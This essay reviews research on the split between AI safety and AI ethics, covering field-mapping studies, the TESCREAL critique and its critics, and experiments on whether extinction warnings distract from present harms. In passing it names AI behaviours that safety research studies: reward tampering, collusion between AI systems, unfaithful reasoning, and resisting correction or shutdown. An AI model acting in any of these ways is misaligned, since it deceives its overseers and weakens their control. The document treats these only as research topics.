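Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also labelled the risks each paper addresses. Some belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study unequal environmental damage, the management of workers by algorithm, data collection without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers study AI agents that tamper with their own reward signals, systems that improve themselves, collusion between AI systems, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

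Seven problems appear in both fields, usually with a different emphasis.

| Shared problem | Emphasis in ethics research | Emphasis in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Explanations that affected people can use | Inner workings, for monitoring and control |
| Poorly specified systems | Misunderstandings and bias in real use | Wrong requirements or assumed capabilities |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Robustness, misuse and loss of control |
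| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Undisclosed training data | Provenance, copyright and abusive content | Memorisation and generalisation |
| Changing data | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands, and recently jailbreaking | Attacks on models |

The overlap is small in places. The list of ethics risks includes "bias in automated decision-making", which appears 843 times in the annotations, and "jailbreaking and cyberattacks", which appears seven times. One of the two authors assigned these labels from titles and abstracts, and nobody checked them independently.

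Papers that engage with the other field tend to be about values and governance, and technical work on robustness almost never does so. This is a practical problem because one safeguard can undermine another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a language model against marginalised groups. A safety team that tests only for toxic output would miss this bias, and so would a fairness team that tests the model before the safeguard is applied.

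AI safety and AI ethics research may be converging. The two fields' titles and abstracts have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

These comparisons depend on which papers count as safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review that supplied some of those papers, searched two academic databases in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. It screened 2,783 candidates, kept 383, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common was "noise and outliers", meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual data. The least common, "undesirable behaviour", includes work on whether an AI agent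 would accept correction.

Most of the safety research in the review is ordinary engineering, and extinction is a minor theme, so a large body of safety work has nothing to do with longtermism. The review cannot establish how much of the safety camp's thinking is longtermist, because it left out most preprints and all forum discussions. Its search terms also included "robust", which was bound to bring in papers about noisy data.

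A broad enough definition of AI safety would eliminate the divide. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the view that AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this definition, work on biased hiring software would count as safety research. They find the view appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

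The divide is partly a result of how the safety community formed. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace the growth of this close-knit community since the early 2000s and identify four activities that sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A computer science student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, choose a job on a career adviser's recommendation, and then follow new research on the community's own forums, without ever needing to attend an ethics conference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

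Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left the ethics community out of their analysis, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that nobody has studied it in comparable depth. The ethics community may have its own reading groups, funders and habits of trust. Without a comparable study, there isn't enough evidence to conclude that the safety community is unusually closed.

### The case against two camps

Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two opposing camps a "false binary". They point out that people also disagree about whether companies should release powerful models openly, whether recent progress is a real leap, and how much control anyone has over the direction of technology. Knowing someone's camp isn't enough to predict their answers to these questions. Many people, such as open-source developers and security professionals, belong to neither camp. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on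 interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found that the safety camp is itself divided.

They worry that the picture of a divided field could become self-fulfilling. When people hold mixed views, some can act as "surprising validators", who tell their own side that the other has a point. As people sort themselves into two groups, fewer validators remain to counter the devil shift.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and found that 77 identified with more than one research area. Researchers in technical, governance and sociotechnical work (the study of how people and AI systems affect each other) broadly agreed on how serious four risks were, and respondents rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks. One interviewee said of the safety and ethics camps that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the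 same".

However, Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together. People who dismiss the other camp's views are less likely to attend. Even there, interviewees found attempts to bridge the fields superficial, and one said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than the others did.

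The main reply to the false-binary argument is that the two fields can disagree on central questions even if the boundary between them is blurred. Bristow and colleagues themselves describe such a disagreement. Besides the dispute over whether uncontrollable AI agents are likely, they find a difference in values. Safety researchers tend towards utilitarian reasoning and aim to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

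Suppose two officials share one team of auditors. One thinks the chance of uncontrollable AI agents is negligible and wants the team to examine software that screens benefit claims. The other thinks such agents could arrive within years and wants the team to test the newest models. They may respect each other and agree that both audits would be useful, but they still have to decide how to use the one team they share.

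Better evidence could narrow the gap, and Bristow and colleagues recommend that opponents design tests together. But the fields also differ over what counts as good evidence. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers had a weaker preference than sociotechnical ones for studies with human participants, and some distrusted interviews and other qualitative methods. And no experiment can settle how much weight future people deserve. It is fair to summarize this dispute as one between two camps, although that is a poor way to classify individuals.

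### Papers and political alliances

Roytburg and Miller argue that the split has spread to policy. They point to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which they think largely neglects bias and fairness, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which does not address catastrophic risks. But a report on safety would probably focus on safety even if its contributors had often written with ethics researchers.

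Co-authorship is a poor guide to political alliance. Writing a paper together takes compatible methods and months of shared work, and is easier with a shared employer, whereas supporting the same bill only requires agreeing on the bill. Two co-authors can also disagree about whether a law should exist at all. Citations are no better a guide, since critics of a field have to cite it. Most campaigners, union officials and legislative staff never appear in conference proceedings, although they do much of the work of passing or blocking a law.

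Sabatier and Weible's test for a coalition was shared beliefs plus coordinated action. Joint letters are a more direct sign of coordination than joint papers, but they don't appear on a map of who writes papers with whom. Bristow and colleagues list several letters as examples of broad collaboration. One asked the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, another sought restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, and a third asked for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems.

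## The TESCREAL argument and its critics

Signing a joint letter with a safety group implies that it is a legitimate partner, which some ethics researchers doubt. Bristow and colleagues describe these researchers' view that AI safety grew out of a set of ideologies that undermines its moral and intellectual legitimacy. The fullest case for this view comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. In Truthdig's transcript of a public conversation between them, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they began using the acronym to save space, because they kept having to list every movement a person belonged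 to in their draft.

### Seven movements and one ancestor

Most of the dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which takes readers through the paper. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that could do most or all of the mental work people do.

| Movement | Central idea | Early landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived, and eventually "posthuman" | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay |
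| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with the help of free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring change too fast to comprehend | An Extropian coined the word in 1991 |
| Cosmism (modern) | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, above all about AI | LessWrong, 2009 |
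| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | The word dates from 2017 |

Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements descend from eugenics through transhumanism, which they say twentieth-century eugenicists developed. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. From 1909 to 1979, California forcibly sterilised people it judged unfit. Huxley, who popularised the idea of transhumanism in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Galton's followers expected their project to take many generations, but by the 1990s genetic engineering and other new technologies seemed to offer the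 same kind of improvement within one. Gebru and Torres call Galton's project first-wave eugenics and the later one second-wave eugenics, and they count the seven movements as examples of the second wave.

They then argue that the movements share people and institutions. Their standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, helped found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

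The movements also share a picture of the future in which AGI will either bring paradise, with no disease, very long lives and trillions of minds among the stars, or kill everyone. Gebru and Torres compare this picture to religious beliefs about the end of the world. They also say that the prejudices of the early eugenicists are still widespread in these circles, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

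The last premise is that the TESCREAL movements have influenced AI development. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind secured his backing after a Singularity conference in 2010. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud.

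Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks and stop trying to build general ones. They argue that engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, and that a system meant for every job gives them no such standard. One of their examples is Galactica, a Meta model advertised as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

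This conclusion doesn't depend on the history. If nobody can test a general system properly, that is true whether or not Galton's ideas influenced its inventors. The history is meant to explain why capable people pursue such a system anyway, and why the public should distrust their promises to make it safe.

The testing argument is sound up to a point. Translation software has a defined job, so a tester can compare its output with good translations, but no list of tests could cover everything people ask of a chatbot. However, a tester can check a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, and a regulator can forbid its use for jobs whose tests it has not passed. The argument therefore better supports refusing a general system a blanket safety certificate than banning it. A defined task also doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the testing. Software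 that ranks job applicants has a narrow purpose, yet companies have sold versions that discriminate.

### Bad ancestors

An idea can be correct even if its origins are disreputable. Chemistry, for example, owes a good deal to alchemists. Gebru and Torres's argument would therefore fail if it were only that AI safety is wrong because a eugenicist popularised transhumanism.

Their better argument is that the old attitudes are still there. Torres found a message that Bostrom had sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for a slur in it but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. Several leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray approvingly, whom Torres and many others regard as a racist. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points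 from candidates with an ordinary IQ.

This evidence concerns living people and recent institutions, so it carries more weight than Huxley's career does. It gives outsiders a reason to ask who makes the decisions in these organisations and whose interests they have in mind. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses it this way, arguing that the humanity in these utopias does not include Black and marginalised people. The evidence is much less useful for judging whether an AI agent would resist being switched off, because people can be right or wrong about that whether or not they are prejudiced.

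The history does bear on one technical question, whether intelligence is a single quantity that some people have more of than others. Early eugenicists thought it was, and some arguments about superintelligence rely on the same assumption, with machines moving up a scale past mice, ordinary people and Einstein. Anyone who thinks the scale is left over from bad psychology has grounds to question those arguments. Other arguments for AI risk don't depend on such a scale, because a machine that was far better than people at hacking and persuasion, but mediocre at everything else, could still do enormous damage.

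The shared origin is also much clearer for some of the seven than for others. Torres calls extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations on transhumanism, so the first four letters stand for something close to one movement. Effective altruism is harder to fit in, because although Torres describes it as what happened when rationalists turned to ethics, its first organisation in Oxford concentrated on global poverty. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres separately connects it to eugenics through the philosopher Peter Singer, who defended infanticide for some disabled babies in a 1980s book. Singer did not get that view from the transhumanists, so the connection, if it holds, is a similarity between two movements rather than a common origin.

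Transhumanists answer the charge of eugenics by saying that people would choose their own enhancements, whereas the old eugenicists used force. Torres replies that a supposedly liberal programme would probably restrict freedom in practice, a prediction that would need its own evidence.

### Shared friends and shared beliefs

Some prominent people, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, do fit most of the seven labels, but that is weak evidence of what everyone else believes. In a community with 20 founders who hold all seven views and 2,000 followers who each hold one, every conference would have the same speakers and every grant would come from the same few donors, but 99 percent of the members would reject or ignore most of the seven views.

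Ozy Brennan makes this objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan accuses Torres of writing as if anyone who believes one of the ideas believes them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Torres's own definitions give some grounds for the complaint. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which Torres wrote for Truthdig before the paper came out, first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". A LessWrong reader who gives money for malaria nets would not meet the first definition but could easily meet the second.

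Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, and claim only that the views drive the race to build it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are a problem even for this weaker claim, because both men came to fear extinction late and from outside the bundle, as Gebru acknowledges. She attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and points out that a former student of Hinton's co-founded OpenAI. She may be right, but it is hard to see what would count against the theory if people inside the bundle are treated as evidence for it and people outside it as converts.

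The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects to the whole method because a critic can discredit anything by putting it into an arbitrary set with bad things. This goes too far, because the TESCREAL set isn't arbitrary. The same people founded, funded and joined several of the movements in it. But the post is right that showing a view belongs to a set can't replace an argument about that view.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher at Vanderbilt University, object from the left. Their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* shares some of the criticism of technology billionaires but maintains that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres leave out. They also fear that condemning all seven will discourage the left from thinking about new technology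 at all. They repeated the argument in November 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*. The word "conspiracy" is unfair, because Gebru and Torres rely on public grants, books and mailing lists, and their argument does not depend on anyone plotting. The point about progressive wings is stronger, because a transhumanist who wants a public health service to offer enhancements to everyone falls under the same label as Thiel but shares very little of his politics.

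Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is as hostile to existential-risk research as Gebru and Torres are, but uses a narrower grouping of three beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best world is the one with the most total well-being) and strong longtermism. Because these are beliefs rather than communities, a critic can check whether a given person holds them. Grba adds that existential-risk studies and effective altruism are not monolithic.

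A simple way to test whether someone's concern about AI depends on longtermism is to ask how likely they think the catastrophe is. Someone who gives AI a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive expects 80 million deaths on average, and needs no theory about future generations to be alarmed. Bostrom estimates that the universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If they all count, cutting the risk by one part in a trillion trillion is worth 10³⁴ lives, more than everyone who has ever lived. On that reasoning, even an extremely improbable danger takes priority over poverty.

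Brennan thinks nearly everyone in the field reasons from the expectation that dangerous AI will arrive soon, and that their disagreement with Torres is about facts. Gebru remembers a different argument. More than ten years ago, after an effective altruism conference, an acquaintance told her that even a minute chance of extinction made AI the most important cause because so many people would live in the future. The TESCREAL acronym covers people who reason in either way.

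The claim about influence is most convincing for the early years. Around 2010 few ordinary investors wanted to fund AGI, and Gebru recalls that many people in the field laughed when Musk first warned about AI. Believers could make a difference then with fairly small sums. By 2023 ChatGPT had reached 100 million users and Microsoft was reportedly investing $10 billion in OpenAI, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but calls the ideologies "no less integral". That is hard to show after 2023, since profit alone would explain the spending.

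### One project or two

Gebru and Torres put Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the same bundle, although Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI development and Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Torres holds that the two sides imagine the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way there. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page introducing the paper, quotes Torres calling the visions of effective altruists and effective accelerationists "more or less identical". Gebru calls utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin, with hope of utopia given as the reason to build AGI and fear of apocalypse as the reason to let only the right people build it.

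Musk is her main example. He warned about DeepMind after Google bought it, then helped found OpenAI. He signed the pause letter in 2023, then founded a new AI company, xAI. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that xAI came a day after the letter, but the chronology in Globaia puts the gap at three months.

Gebru's account fits people who both warn about AGI and build it. It fits Yudkowsky badly, since he has no AI company that would gain from the fear and he wants AGI development to stop. Brennan nevertheless concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. On this view, the acronym is useful to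 a newcomer who can't follow what the two sides disagree about.

The comparison also shows the limits of the acronym, since knowing that a senator believes in elections doesn't help anyone predict their vote on a tax bill. Yudkowsky belongs with Andreessen if people are grouped by their hopes for the distant future, but with Torres if they are grouped by what they want governments to do now. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Gebru wants nobody to build general systems at all. If someone showed how to make AGI safe, many safety advocates would want it, but Gebru and Torres would not. Until then, both sides could oppose the same data centre or training run.

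This comparison leaves out a danger that Torres sees in Yudkowsky's position. Torres argues that utopian movements turned violent in the twentieth century when they combined a perfect end with the belief that ends justify means, and Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on data centres even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan answers that Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty, that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres does not explain how to enforce a moratorium without some threat of force. Torres's worry is reasonable, but compliance with a ban is voluntary if nobody will enforce it.

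### What the acronym did in politics

The term spread quickly through the press and universities. Brennan mentions endorsements in Scientific American and the Financial Times, and a TIME profile of Gebru summarised the argument. The bibliography dblp lists the paper in a special issue called "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power", alongside the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the paper, and the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group concerned with human genetic technologies, reposted its abstract.

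The acronym's effect on legislation is undocumented. Neither the people who coined it nor critics such as Brennan point to a hearing, bill or vote that it changed. A legislative aide may well have read about TESCREAL and become warier of safety groups, but that would leave no public trace. The label failed to shame at least one person, Andreessen, who put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

The acronym more plausibly discouraged joint work between ethics and safety groups. An ethics researcher who accepts the argument has a reason to refuse any partnership, even on a rule both groups want, because it would lend respectability to what they see as a eugenic project. This is what Gieryn calls expulsion. Gebru has welcomed statements from other AI researchers who blame effective altruism for the talk of extinction, and wants more of them to speak out.

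The timing, though, suggests that the hostility predates the term TESCREAL. Gebru says effective altruism put her off when she first heard of it, more than ten years before the conversation, and Piper was explaining the two-faction quarrel to general readers in August 2022. When Gebru and her colleagues answered the pause letter in 2023, they also asked for different things than its authors did, including attention to exploited workers, synthetic text and false arrests based on face recognition. Neither Gebru and Torres nor their critics describe an ethics group that took up the term and then stopped working with safety groups.

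### The charge of transhumanism from the right

Conservatives arrived at a similar complaint independently. In 2004, after the American fights over cloning and embryo research, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama wrote in Foreign Policy that transhumanism was among the world's most dangerous ideas. Fukuyama, who had served on President George W. Bush's bioethics council, worried chiefly about equality, because people with enhanced bodies and minds might claim superior rights. Gebru and Torres could agree with much of this argument, which Fukuyama published 19 years before their acronym appeared.

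AI has revived conservative opposition to transhumanism. Bannon's War Room programme has a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, whose 2023 book *Dark Aeon* presents transhumanism as a war against humanity. In September 2025 Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference that Americanism could not coexist with a transhumanist revolution. Like Gebru and Torres, these critics accuse a few rich men of trying to replace ordinary people and of making a god out of a machine, which to a Christian conservative is idolatry.

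The two groups of critics differ more in their remedies. Gebru and Torres object to eugenics because it harmed disabled people and racial minorities, and Torres has called for lower birthrates and more attention to Indigenous thought. Many conservative critics want higher birthrates and base their objections on the belief that God created human beings with a fixed nature. The two groups could work together to block a project they both detest, but they would have trouble agreeing on a law.

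There is no good evidence that the charge has changed a vote in Congress. Hawley gave his speech two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Bannon and his allies had already attacked transhumanism for years, but they also objected to the moratorium because of jobs, children and the power of large technology companies. Any one of those concerns would have been enough reason to oppose it.

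## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Gebru has another objection to extinction warnings, which doesn't depend on the history of the TESCREAL movements. At the digital rights conference RightsCon in June 2023, she described the warnings as a diversion by some of the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) groups her remarks with similar ones as the "Distraction Argument", which holds that talk of extinction takes attention and resources away from harm that AI already does.

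The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a version of it in Nature in 2016, and several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence drew the public away from more pressing issues. The argument became common in 2023, after the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Four weeks later, Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

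People with very different interests use the argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, groups the complaint that fear of doom holds back progress with the complaint that it draws attention away from concrete harms. Someone who makes the first complaint usually wants less regulation than someone who makes the second.

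### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Extinction warnings take a large share of them.
3. Without the warnings, much of that share would go to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve it more.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain the distraction argument more fully than most. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can't study every risk at once. People also copy each other's worries, so a whole society can fixate on one subject. An asteroid could wipe out humanity too, but governments spend little on stopping one because a strike is improbable and other problems are more urgent. Richards and colleagues want extinction from AI treated similarly, with some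 research but no place among global priorities.

The first premise is true of any one committee or newsroom in a given week. It is less clearly true of attention to AI as a whole, because the total has grown so much. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI one year, 60 of them on present harms and 10 on extinction. The next year it runs 300, with 150 on present harms and 60 on extinction. Present harms have fallen from 60 to 50 percent of the coverage, but readers get 90 more stories about them. Whether the extinction stories displaced stories about present harms depends on what the editor would otherwise have printed, which could have been more stories about biased software or stories unrelated to AI.

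That makes the third premise the hardest to establish, and Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for it. Their reconstruction differs slightly from the list above because it starts from four effects that critics attribute to extinction talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies that habitually discuss the future, and politicians who habitually legislate for it.

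They accept that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. AI executives were already powerful, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the danger of their products. Companies also react to present harms that hurt their brands, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes.

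These are good replies to the claim that extinction talk *caused* the four effects. They are weaker on lost opportunities, because a legislature that passes bills on deepfakes might have passed more of them if it had not also spent months on a catastrophe bill. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction. A regulator worried about bias might make developers clean their training data, for example, while one worried about extinction might consider that useless. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.)

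Money and public interest did not obviously shift away from AI ethics after the extinction warnings of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or rose, and that ethics organisations continued to receive funding. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. Gebru's institute, DAIR, also received a larger grant than before. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so awards made that August are weak evidence of how the warnings affected donors later.

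The best example for those who say extinction warnings distract from present harms is the British summit of November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction or catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave local air pollution to others. This is reasonable, but a minister who spends a year preparing such a summit has less time for other issues.

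### What people worry about after reading the warnings

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings distract individual readers from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

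One group of participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

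If extinction headlines distract people, the numbers for immediate risks in this table should be negative.

| Rating after extinction headlines | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
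| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by luck.

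Six of the seven effects on immediate risks are positive, though only one is significant. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which is about as large as any other effect in the table and just misses the usual threshold for significance. Defenders of the distraction argument could fairly cite this drop, but it was probably due to chance. The third experiment, in which more people answered the same question and each rated every statement instead of just one, found a small rise.

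Participants in every group also thought immediate risks more likely than existential ones. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, although one category includes human extinction and the other includes biased decisions and lost jobs. Perhaps they gave a high score to anything that sounded serious. Ratings like these don't require participants to choose between risks, whereas a committee chair with limited time has to leave some out.

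The results therefore count against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers indifferent to present harms. They cover only one sitting and five headlines, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

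Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote with Lazar and Howard in 2023, has withdrawn the argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports that he responded to the experiments by admitting that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the feared harm had occurred in neither case. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

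### What legislators and editors attend to

Some recent studies describe the agendas that Hoes and Gilardi could not measure. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by American state AI committees with research on how people use computers. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61 percent of the reports and misinformation in 44 percent. The reports put significantly less emphasis on severe but unlikely dangers than the research did. This is the opposite of what one would expect if extinction warnings were distracting the state committees from present harms.

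Few federal AI documents cover present harms such as discrimination, but this does not show that extinction warnings are the cause. Of the 684 documents counted in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), 597 (87 percent) did not cover unfair discrimination at all and only 37 covered it well. But 94 percent did not cover toxic content either, a category that includes child sexual abuse material, which hardly any politician considers unimportant. Most of the documents probably deal with a narrow subject and leave out nearly everything else. Evidence of displacement would have to show coverage of discrimination falling over time as coverage of extinction rose.

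*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Two of them were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the Senate held hearings on present harms even when extinction warnings were new and prominent.

Editors have their own reasons for what they print. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that American outlets' coverage of discrimination, toxic content and malicious use varies with their political leaning, so an outlet that ignores biased software may be doing so because of its politics. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news stresses caution about AI more than innovation or collaboration, and connects this to a general preference for bad news. That preference could increase coverage of both extinction and wrongful arrests.

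All of this evidence needs updating because attention to extinction rose sharply in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a warning by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, went viral, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly supported it. A much better test than five headlines would be to count bills, hearings and news stories on discrimination, surveillance and labour before and after this surge, and check whether they fell while those on other AI subjects did not.

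### Which warnings move people to act

Extinction may not get much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

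Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to take actions such as signing a petition or writing to a representative. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked only fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds, one of the groups where it did better.

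The test's forced choices show campaigners which message people prefer, but even the winner could be too weak to get anyone to sign anything. With only three messages per theme, wording also matters a lot, and a single line about a chatbot therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, because they thought retraining was up to them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a similar result from a survey experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Forecasts that AI would soon transform the economy made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

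In a larger British trial, Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, gave each of 3,467 people one of 11 arguments about AI. Its own account, *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026), reports that environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job loss ranked much lower, and extinction came last. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear was. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the index scores as 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs and 14 for extinction, and adds that over a quarter of participants signed a real petition. The two trials had similar results for extinction, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, so it is unclear whether one would also beat jobs in America.

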